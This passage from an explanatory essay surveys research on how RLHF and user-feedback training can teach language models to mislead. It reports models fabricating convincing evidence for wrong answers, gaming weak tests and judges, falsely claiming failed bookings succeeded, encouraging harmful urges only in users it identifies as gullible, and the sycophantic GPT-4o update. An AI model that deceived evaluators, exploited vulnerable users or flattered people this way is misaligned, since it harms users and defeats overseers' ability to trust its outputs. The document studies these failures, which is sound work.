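Developers can also try to change how people judge. Hosking and colleagues recommend using trained and incentivised annotators. The evidence is better for training than for incentives, which may achieve little on their own. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people reviewing labels suggested by AI, bonuses for top performers made no meaningful difference.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) had people compare short routes of a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle loses a point per move and gains one for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination. One route might pick up a coin while heading the wrong way, and another might earn nothing yet but head straight for the destination. People can judge such routes by the points collected so far (*partial return*) or by how far the driving falls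 short of the best possible decisions (*regret*). An RLHF algorithm has to assume that people use one of these criteria, and it learns incorrectly from their comparisons if they use the other.

The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards a chosen criterion:

- Displaying each route's score on that criterion shifted people's choices clearly towards it, whichever criterion it was. Each condition had about 40 participants.
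- Teaching people to calculate the score themselves also worked for both criteria, with ten people per condition. When they moved on to a different game, the training carried over for partial return but not for regret, perhaps because regret was tiring to work out.
- Changing the question had a smaller effect. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly towards partial return, compared with "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect.

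The reward functions learned from these choices also mostly improved, although they got worse when people were taught partial return. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to favour a third criterion moved people significantly towards regret instead. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see such interventions as practical tools for improving feedback, but the question's effect means that a designer can also shift people's answers unintentionally.

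Annotators' preferences can be weakly held. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers and then explain why, but on some trials secretly presented the rejected answer as their choice before they explained it. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. One had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but when shown the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, praised it as "specific and accurate".

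Ordinary annotation doesn't involve such tricks, and people might defend a real choice more firmly if they cared about the subject. But their judgments can still be swayed, so a careless interface or a persuasive answer can distort feedback, just as a good instruction can improve it. When Hosking and colleagues asked people to look for errors before giving an overall score, the scores more closely reflected the errors they had found. This improves feedback only to the extent that people can find the errors.

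Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught all their participants the true scoring rules, so the participants only had to learn how to apply them. Annotators of chatbot answers often lack the facts they need. An instruction to put accuracy before agreement would help an annotator who suspects that the claim that sugar makes children hyperactive is false but likes the friendlier reply. An annotator who believes the claim would follow the same instruction and still choose the sycophantic answer, because she thinks it is the accurate one.

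## The disputed experiment in which training made wrong answers more convincing

Training can exploit annotators' preference for agreeable and confident answers, but that preference alone doesn't prove that RLHF makes a model fool people more often. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF, on questions whose correct answers the researchers knew. After training, evaluators approved more answers although accuracy had barely changed, and they accepted far more of the wrong ones.

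The paper appeared at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, in 2025. That December, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the result may come from faults in how the models were trained. They accept that RLHF can reward misleading answers, but argue that this experiment provides little evidence of how often that happens in ordinary training.

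### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Wen and colleagues kept two of each question's four answer options, the right one and the wrong one that had tempted the most people. The model chose one and argued for it. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem from a collection called APPS. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

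The experiment used Llama 2 for reading and Deepseek-Coder for programming. Both models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024. They first learned to imitate example answers, then went through reinforcement learning.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on verdicts that people in an earlier study gave on arguments about QuALITY questions. The general one was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users pick the better of two models' replies.

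For the programming task, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the verdicts of real evaluators, who agreed with each other only slightly more (0.63). The verdicts had a lower correlation with actual correctness (0.49).

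People then judged outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had produced them. For the reading task, 35 freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Three minutes is far too short to read 5,000 tokens but long enough to search for a quotation. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. After a practice round, Wen and colleagues had also dropped freelancers who agreed blindly with the model and students who were careless or cheated. The remaining evaluators were probably more attentive than typical annotators.

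### Approval rose and accuracy did not

Evaluators stated how confident they were that an output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. The changes after training were large under all three rewards:

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
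| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The paper's abstract gives the increase in approved wrong outputs as 24.1% for reading (with the task-specific reward) and 18.3% for programming, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted wrong outputs about 60% more often after training in both tasks. The comparison covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from the model failing on different questions.

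After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time, partly because "not sure" counted as disapproval. An evaluator who was unsure about a right answer was therefore marked wrong. But uncertainty cannot explain why evaluators approved more wrong answers.

For the general reward, Wen and colleagues also report that accuracy fell by 1.8 points. This makes it possible to work out where the extra approval came from. Approved outputs are either right or wrong, and evaluators' errors are either approved wrong outputs or rejected right ones. It follows that

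$$\text{share of outputs both wrong and approved} = \frac{\text{approval} + \text{error rate} - \text{accuracy}}{2}$$

The error rate rose by 7.4 points, so the share of answers that were wrong but accepted rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8)/2 = 9.3 points. Overall approval rose by 9.4 points, which means nearly all of the apparent improvement came from wrong answers that people now accepted.

Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, so the overall increase did not come from a few gullible people. Evaluators didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on reading questions from both versions of the model, and for programs the model wrote after training, they spent slightly longer (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The evidence is weakest for programming, where there were only ten evaluators and the rise in their error rates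 barely reached statistical significance.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness and had people judge 160 of the same questions. Accuracy improved, and false approvals rose much less than before. This suggests that the faulty rewards, not reinforcement learning in general, taught the models to mislead.

### How wrong outputs convinced people

One reading question was what the Belphins in a science fiction story are. The right answer was robots, but both before and after training, the model answered that they were aliens. Before training, it supported this with a quotation about how happy everybody was, which an evaluator noticed had nothing to do with the question. After training, it wrote that the Belphins came from another solar system and had a different physiology, and added quotations to match. An evaluator thought this argument "provides the evidence needed".

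The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. The model made up evidence both before and after training. Some of it was nonsense before training, but afterward it was plausible and on topic.

In one programming problem, customers queue for 25-rouble cinema tickets, each with a single note of 25, 50 or 100 roubles. The program must determine whether a clerk who starts with no money can sell everyone a ticket and give the right change. The starting model's program checked the notes of the previous two customers, and evaluators easily saw that this would fail at the front of the queue, where there aren't two previous customers. The trained model's program was also wrong but had no such obvious mistake. It passed all five tests its evaluator wrote, and she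 accepted it.

Training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests, and evaluators also wrote simple tests, so programs that passed the first set tended to pass the second. After training, wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators relied more on testing, where the trained model was strongest. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, yet evaluators rejected it because its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

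As with the robot hand, neither pattern requires intentional deception. A detector that had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a deliberately sabotaged model did little better than chance on code from this model.

### The story that was missing from training

Chandna and colleagues set out to build on this work. They re-ran the reading task with the general reward, and again the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues had released picked B in 88.5% of cases. A model that reads the story and tries to answer should not favor one letter so heavily, so they inspected the code.

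They found that the code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens before the model saw it. To estimate how often this removed necessary information, they gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not in 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. These figures depend on an AI model's judgement, though GPT-4o answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when it had the full text.

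Under these conditions, the model had little room to improve by answering more accurately. If the shortened story gives enough information to answer 12% of the questions, a model that gets all of those right and guesses the rest scores about 56%, and the starting model already scored about 52%. The model also had to choose an option each time, so it could not earn reward by saying that the answer was unclear. The robot hand that hovered in front of the camera had a similar problem early in training, when real grasps rarely worked.

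The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story. Only the story determines whether the Belphins are robots or aliens, so an argument for aliens would have earned the same reward in either case. Such a reward model can still learn that right answers tend to come with certain kinds of argument, but it cannot check quotations against the story. Chandna and colleagues say the paper never mentions the choice to leave out the story. An appendix table does list the inputs, and the passage is not among them, but a reader could easily miss that this prevented the reward models from checking the arguments.

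They then gave both the model and the reward model the full story, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and gave the reward model more detailed instructions for judging the argument. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72% during training, according to their note comparing the results with the original. In an appendix to the version they first posted, they report a rise from 36% to 70%. The starting points differ, but both final figures are well above the original experiment's, which was about 50%.

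In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but removed the full story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the text explains most of the improvement. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, even though the text was missing. This counts against their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the pattern. The newer model or the new instructions must have contributed to the change, and they did not test which.

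They also use a narrower standard than Wen and colleagues did, looking for reward that rises while accuracy falls. Wen and colleagues required only that approval rise by more than accuracy. A model whose accuracy stays at chance while its arguments get more persuasive would meet Wen and colleagues' standard but not the narrower one.

### How far the critique reaches

Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three set-ups. They did not repeat the reading task with the task-specific reward, though the same two faults affected it. They also did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often their more accurate model would have fooled people on the questions it still got wrong. They cite a limited computing budget, because each run took about three days on eight high-end processors.

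For the programming task, they only inspected the experiment's code and ran small checks. The code cut off 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense programs that are harder to read. But in their December 2025 post, they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

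The faults also don't invalidate the human verdicts. Evaluators had the complete story and still approved many more wrong answers after the model's training. The critique does undermine the claim that a "standard RLHF pipeline" produced those answers.

### Does missing information imitate a hurried judge?

Wen and colleagues replied in the same post. They said they had deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model because people with little time cannot check a long article against every argument a model makes. Earlier research on debate had also used judges who could not read the whole story. The team still regards the misleading behaviour as unintended because they never instructed the models to deceive or trained them on examples of deception. They said the stories were shortened in a way that is common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing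 power than the leading laboratories may have the same problem.

The argument about hurried judges has some merit, because annotators do rate answers about documents they haven't read, and a reward model trained on their ratings will learn what sounds right. But a person with three minutes can look up a suspicious quotation, which the reward model could not do. The chance that she will check makes it riskier for the model being trained to invent quotations. Chandna and colleagues add that the judges in the earlier research had help, including a tool that marked whether a quotation appeared in the story.

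The defence of the shortened stories is weaker. Withholding the text from the reward model at least crudely imitates an evaluator who hasn't read it, but cutting the text given to the model being trained doesn't imitate anything about evaluators, and it keeps that model from earning approval honestly. A developer who discovered this in a product would fix it. It may well happen by accident, as the reply suggests, but then the experiment is evidence about a particular engineering mistake, not about RLHF in general.

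The programming result is therefore more trustworthy than the reading result. The reading result shows what training can do when the model can't find the right answer and the reward can't identify it. Its 24-point increase is weak evidence about systems that can read the documents they are asked about. In the programming task, most problem descriptions were complete and the reward resembled how the evaluators really worked. That result is still hard to generalise from, because it came from one small model and ten evaluators. The reward also used two tests out of an average of 34, and a company with a good set of tests would use more.

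### Later evidence

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the human study. The nearest recent evidence comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), in which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each solution was correct, and its votes were the only measure of correctness in the reward. The judge saw each question and written solution in full, and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself.

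Accuracy on new problems rose to a peak of about 73%. After that, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. A model trained against an answer key reached 77%. When the judge was even weaker, the model exploited it faster. The paper is mainly about a remedy in which a second player criticises each solution.

This result answers part of the critique. The model and the judge both had all the information they needed, so a model can gain approval while its accuracy declines even when no text is missing, if the judge lacks the skill to use that information. Accuracy also rose early in training, so a short run can look like a success, and the improvement in Chandna and colleagues' single run does not rule out a later decline. However, the judge was an AI model that never changed during training, and its weaknesses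 may differ from a person's.

Other studies measured misleading language without testing whether it led people to wrong verdicts. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of its responses the top rating, and in one of the paper's benchmarks the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were technically true but misleading. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for changing a listener's belief. When the listener was stubborn, the number of invented claims per conversation rose from about one to more than six after 100 steps of training. Ordinary RLHF rewards persuasion much less directly, so this result is better evidence of how models behave when only persuasion is rewarded than of how ordinary RLHF affects them.

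Training on preferences does not increase every kind of dishonesty. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) examined models that pretend to comply with a harmful request but give a deliberately useless answer. Across six publicly available model versions, those with preference training did this slightly less often than those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. This behaviour differs from arguing well for a wrong answer, and a sample of six could easily miss a moderate effect.

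There is good reason to think that training rewards misleading answers when evaluators cannot check them, but there is no reliable estimate of how large the effect is in ordinary RLHF. A better estimate would require a fairly simple experiment in which the model and the reward model can both read the whole story during training, and people then have three minutes to judge the model's answers. The model's accuracy would probably rise, as it did for Chandna and colleagues, but it is unclear how many of the remaining wrong answers people would accept. If the model is right more often but argues better when it is wrong, people could end up with fewer errors overall but be less likely to catch each one.

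## Simulated users who can be manipulated

Annotators usually tell the model nothing about themselves, so training can only reward tricks that work on annotators in general. But users mention their jobs, debts and worries, and some chatbots store notes on them between conversations. A model trained on users' ratings could therefore learn to give bad advice only to the people who will rate that advice highly.

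Companies have good reason to train on user ratings, which cost nothing to collect and reflect what customers like. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users, with language models playing people who sought help and rated the replies. The paper calls a user *gameable* if harmful behaviour can win positive feedback from them.

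### Four settings and a thumbs up

The experiments began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training. It talked to simulated users in four settings:

| Setting | The user's situation | What training taught the model |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to give in to a harmful urge, such as drinking or stealing | Encourage the urge |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of her sight | Claim success, stall, or talk her out of the trip |
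| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks about a disputed topic and reveals her opinion | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

Simulated users rated the replies from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. They then trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, a method that learns from individual good or bad examples without needing pairs to compare. The updated model talked to new users, and the cycle repeated.

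When every user was gameable, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The model behaved well almost everywhere at first, and could find the harmful replies only by occasionally producing a slightly worse one that users rewarded. Its safety training did not prevent this. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also learned the harmful behaviour.

### Two gullible users in a hundred

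In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues mixed gameable users with others who rated honest advice highly, since most people who ask a therapist about their drinking don't want encouragement to drink. The model's input included notes on each user's background and character, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

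One test used two versions of a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and could barely stay awake at work. He asked whether to take the little he had left. The model urged him to stay off methamphetamine and look for other ways to cope when the notes about him described him as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family, but told him to take the drug when they described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance. In this model's training run, 10% of users were gameable.

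The researchers also had the model write out its reasons before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though in this case it also wrote that it should validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". Williams and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces a reply.

The model also learned to target gameable users when nothing in their descriptions suggested gullibility. In follow-up experiments, half the users were gameable, and in one experiment the notes on the two groups differed only in favourite colour. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to users who liked red and proper advice to those who liked blue. It learned this faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible, perhaps because a safety-trained model is at first more careful with such users.

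In another version there were no notes, and both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. Some users who would have preferred honest advice got harmful advice because the model misclassified them.

### Why a rare group is enough

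An invented example shows why the size of the group matters so little. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a harmful urge, and 20 of them are gullible. They give these ratings out of ten:

| | Honest advice | Encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Gullible user | 5 | 9 |
| Other user | 7 | 2 |

If the model can't tell which users are gullible, giving everyone honest advice earns an average of 6.96 points, and encouraging everyone earns 2.14. Compared with honest advice, encouragement earns 4 more points with each gullible user and 5 fewer with each of the others, so it would score higher on average only if more than 5/9 of users (56%) were gullible.

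If the model can tell the gullible users from the others, it can encourage the 20 who are gullible and advise the other 980 honestly, for an average of 7.04. This is the best available policy, whether there are two gullible users or two hundred. The formula for the best solution under RLHF also applies to each question separately, so users of a rare kind get the replies that they themselves rate highly. Training contains fewer examples of these users, which slows the learning but doesn't change the best policy.

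The cue has to be fairly accurate, especially when gullible users are rare. Suppose 90% of the gullible users mention a lucky charm, and 1% of the others do. About 28 people mention one, of whom 18 (65%) are gullible. That is above the 56% threshold, so training favours encouraging all 28. If 5% of the others mention a charm, the 18 gullible users are only 27% of the group, and training favours honest advice again.

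### Average scores

In this example, learning to exploit 20 people raises the average rating from 6.96 to 7.04, which would look like a slight improvement. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a gullible user.

Standard tests also failed to reveal the problem. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored almost the same as before training, and the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the starting model. The test questions came from situations different from those in training and contained none of the cues that the models had learned to respond to.

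A developer could instead have an AI judge read conversations like those used in training. The judge caught open encouragement in the therapy and politics settings but often missed the subtler steering in the other two. Even this check would be hard for outside testers, who don't have the training conversations.

### Safety data and an AI judge

As one remedy, the researchers mixed examples of good behaviour into each round of training. They took these from hh-rlhf, the Anthropic dataset in which Sharma and colleagues had found a preference for agreement, and from a second safety dataset. In the therapy setting, this reduced harmful behaviour only a little, even when safety data made up three quarters of the training material. But it improved scores on the standard tests, which made the model look safer than it was. The safety examples probably rarely resembled a conversation with a gullible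 user, so the model could learn from them and still exploit such users.

The other remedy was to use GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues tried basing the filter on a general instruction, on a set of written principles, and on a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was best in every setting.

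Filtering failed in two ways. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline ones that passed. In the booking setting, filtering could stop the model from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking at all, for instance by casting doubt on the trip. As with the robot hand, the model exploited a single blind spot in the evaluator. The judge let many such replies through, although its instructions explained that users could not see the tool's errors and gave hiding an error as an example of deception.

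AI judges are still poor at detecting this kind of manipulation. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, had 15 models act as company chatbots and gave them a hidden goal, such as getting a customer to accept a voucher worth less than her refund. Judges without special training averaged at most 62% accuracy at spotting replies that used a customer's vulnerability to push the goal, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained for the task reached 79%, but were less accurate on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training.

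Twelve of the 15 models used a customer's distress or money troubles to push the hidden goal. Among the nine open models, saying that money was extremely tight, rather than no issue, raised the rate of this exploitation by 10.4 percentage points. GPT-6.1-sol was an exception, pushing the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies. The results suggest that many models can already exploit signs of vulnerability, and that training would only have to reward this behavior. They don't show that feedback teaches exploitation, because Jiang and colleagues gave the models their goals through instructions.

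### Rating the advice after the purchase

A user who mistakenly believes she has a plane ticket gives the chatbot a good rating, but she would rate it differently at the airport. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether later ratings make better training data.

The main setting was an online shop. A simulated customer wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, at the lowest price. The assistant had a list of three products' features, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer then bought a product or left. For training, a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played customers who had visited two such shops and chose the one with better service. In the ordinary version, they chose right after the conversation. In the hindsight version, they first learned whether their purchase had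 the feature they needed.

The customer's true benefit was 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if she bought a product that lacked the feature. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid. For example, if suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, her benefit would be 1 for buying the cheaper one and 0.77 for the more expensive one.

In one comparison using Llama 2, training on immediate feedback produced an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true benefit averaged −0.71, meaning that customers were on average worse off than if they had bought nothing. Training on feedback given with hindsight produced a lower average rating, 0.41, but a higher average true benefit, 0.18.

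Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with assistants based on Llama 3, whose answers had been generated in advance. Each person used one assistant and rated it twice, before and after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. People who bought nothing received no new information between the two ratings.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
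| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that looked only at those would have no reason to prefer the more honest assistant. The purchases were imaginary, however, and both assistants had learned from simulated customers. Real people in the study fared better with the hindsight-trained assistant, but the study didn't test training on real people's delayed ratings.

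*Machine Bullshit*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examined how training on immediate feedback changed the assistant's claims about the cheapest product. Before training, the Llama 3 assistant said the product had the desired feature in 87.5% of cases when it did and 11.8% when it didn't. After training, the figures were 97.8% and 67.9%. The gap had shrunk from about 76 points to 30, so customers could learn much less from a "yes". When the assistant had no information about the feature, it claimed the product had it 84.5% of the time, up from 20.9%. Its answers to multiple-choice questions suggest that training had weakened the link between the facts and what it told customers, without confusing it much about the products.

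### Why waiting helps

A customer who rates the assistant immediately has to predict how the purchase will turn out. Like the evaluator in Lang and colleagues' model, she bases her rating on expected value under her own beliefs, which the assistant has just influenced.

Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution. An honest assistant says so, and the user leaves with a value of 0. A dishonest assistant makes her 90% sure that the cheapest set has it. If a suitable set is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, she expects a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from buying it, so the dishonest assistant scores higher.

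With hindsight, a simulator's prediction W replaces her beliefs. Write V for the value to her of each possible outcome *o*:

$$\text{hindsight value} = \sum_o W(o \mid \text{purchase}) \, V(o)$$

The simulator's prediction depends on the product she bought and not on the sales talk, so praising the television no longer improves its predicted performance. If the simulator is right, buying the set scores −1. Even if it wrongly finds 8K resolution one time in ten, the average score is −0.8, still worse than the honest assistant's 0. Consistent with this, when Liang and colleagues used the small assistant model itself as the simulator, true benefit was 0.12, not far below the 0.18 they got with the large one.

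Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant therefore has no incentive to distort the outcomes. This is true for any given purchase, but the assistant still influences which purchase the customer makes. If a simulator consistently overrated one brand, training would favour assistants that steered customers towards it.

### Outcomes that are hidden, late or never known

Customers who learn how a purchase turned out still may not know what the alternatives were. In one of the paper's examples, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop had a suitable one for $770 and another for $950, but the hindsight-trained assistant told her that the $950 model was the only suitable option. She bought it, and it did have adjustable racks, so she had no apparent reason to complain. She would have had to see the full list to discover that she had overpaid by $180. Liang and colleagues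 also tested feedback that revealed the full list, but real customers rarely get one.

People who take no action may learn even less. A customer talked out of a good purchase has no product to test. Similarly, the user in the booking experiment who decided against the trip never found out that the booking tool had failed. Hindsight feedback might not correct this kind of steering.

Other consequences arrive after the rating. Liang and colleagues prove that if an evaluator sees *N* further steps of what happens, the value she misses when comparing two outcomes is at most

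$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

Here r<sub>max</sub> and r<sub>min</sub> are the best and worst possible rewards at each step, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much each step counts compared with the one before. Seeing thirty steps cuts the maximum error by 96% when γ = 0.9, but by only 26% when γ = 0.99, because distant consequences then matter nearly as much as close ones. A shopper finds out about a television's resolution within a day, but someone who takes bad pension advice may not find out it was bad for thirty years.

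Developers could ask real people again later instead of simulating the outcome. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for tracking how users' evaluations change, because a single judgement made during the conversation can mislead when the consequences come later. Asking again would catch advice that failed, if people noticed the failure.

People can keep believing something false even after acting on it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied real conversations with Claude, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions received more approval than average. Where there were signs that users had acted on the advice, approval fell below average if Claude had made moral judgements or personal decisions for them. Some had sent messages it drafted and regretted it. But approval stayed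 above average when users had acted on false beliefs. The ratings don't include people's reasons, but these users may still have held the beliefs, and someone who still believes a conspiracy theory has no reason to give a lower rating to the chatbot that confirmed it.

### How far simulated users stand in for people

Williams and colleagues built much of the incentive to manipulate into their simulations. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting, users who took the harmful action had a good experience and could then rate the chatbot more highly. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic and claim only that such feedback can teach manipulation, not that it often does. Their simulated users therefore provide good evidence about the training method but only weak evidence about the public. Real users would still be a concern if a small minority rewarded harmful replies and the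 chatbot could identify those users, which is plausible. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 later offered evidence from a deployed product.

Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customers with people. In ten scenarios, each judged by 30 participants, the simulation chose the same shop as the majority every time, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But ten scenarios is a small sample. A simulation that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match all ten about once in twenty tries. Majority voting also removes unusual users, so a simulation could match the majority in every scenario and still misrepresent the 2% of users whom a model might learn to exploit.

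There is some evidence from real people on both points. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which people took advice from GPT-4o with a hidden objective. Their odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the adviser as helpful. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 interactions in the Claude conversations. That is rarer than the 2% in the therapy experiment, and a vulnerable person won't necessarily reward bad advice. But a service with a million conversations a day would have more than 3,000 such interactions to train on each day.

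## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. The new version flattered people and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, as well as complimenting users excessively, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the update's withdrawal, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

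### What changed in training

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behavior. The weight given to each signal affects what the model learns.

The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data. One change added a reward signal computed from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had reason to expect this to help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

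An invented example shows how several harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. A user writes that she will resign tomorrow and put her savings into a shop. An honest reply points out that she hasn't budgeted for rent, and a flattering one praises her courage. Suppose the primary signal scores the honest reply 0.3 higher, while newer signals score the flattering reply 0.5 higher. If the primary signal has weight *w* and the newer ones share the rest, the honest reply leads by

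$$0.3w - 0.5(1 - w)$$

When the primary signal has all the weight, the honest reply leads by 0.3. Suppose three changes each move 15% of the total weight to a newer signal. The honest reply still leads by 0.18 after one change and by 0.06 after two, but after the third, the flattering reply leads by 0.06. A team that tested each change alone would have seen the honest reply lead by 0.18 every time.

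OpenAI published limited evidence for its explanation of the update's sycophancy. It called the explanation an early assessment and wrote that the changes "may have played a part". Neither of its posts gives the weights of the reward signals or compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, which would be the most direct test. OpenAI also wrote that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general effect.

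The shorter post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback. It also says OpenAI already used thumbs ratings to teach its models. The ratings were therefore not new to training, and an outsider can't tell how much more they counted in April than before.

### Why the tests did not stop it

Before release, the combined model generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users. Someone who asks for reassurance about a bad plan isn't malicious, so these tests would probably have missed even severe sycophancy.

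The company also ran A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new model and compare their behaviour with that of other users. It looked at thumbs ratings, choices between two replies and patterns of use. Users who tried the update seemed to like it. This was weak evidence that the update was good, because the tests relied partly on the same kind of rating as the training. A model that has learned to get thumbs-ups should get more of them in a test, whether or not its advice has improved.

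The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but nobody explicitly flagged it. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, which may have been the same problem described differently. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back a model with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update because trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

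The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night, to reduce the worst effects, it changed the system prompt (the instructions that the model receives before each conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

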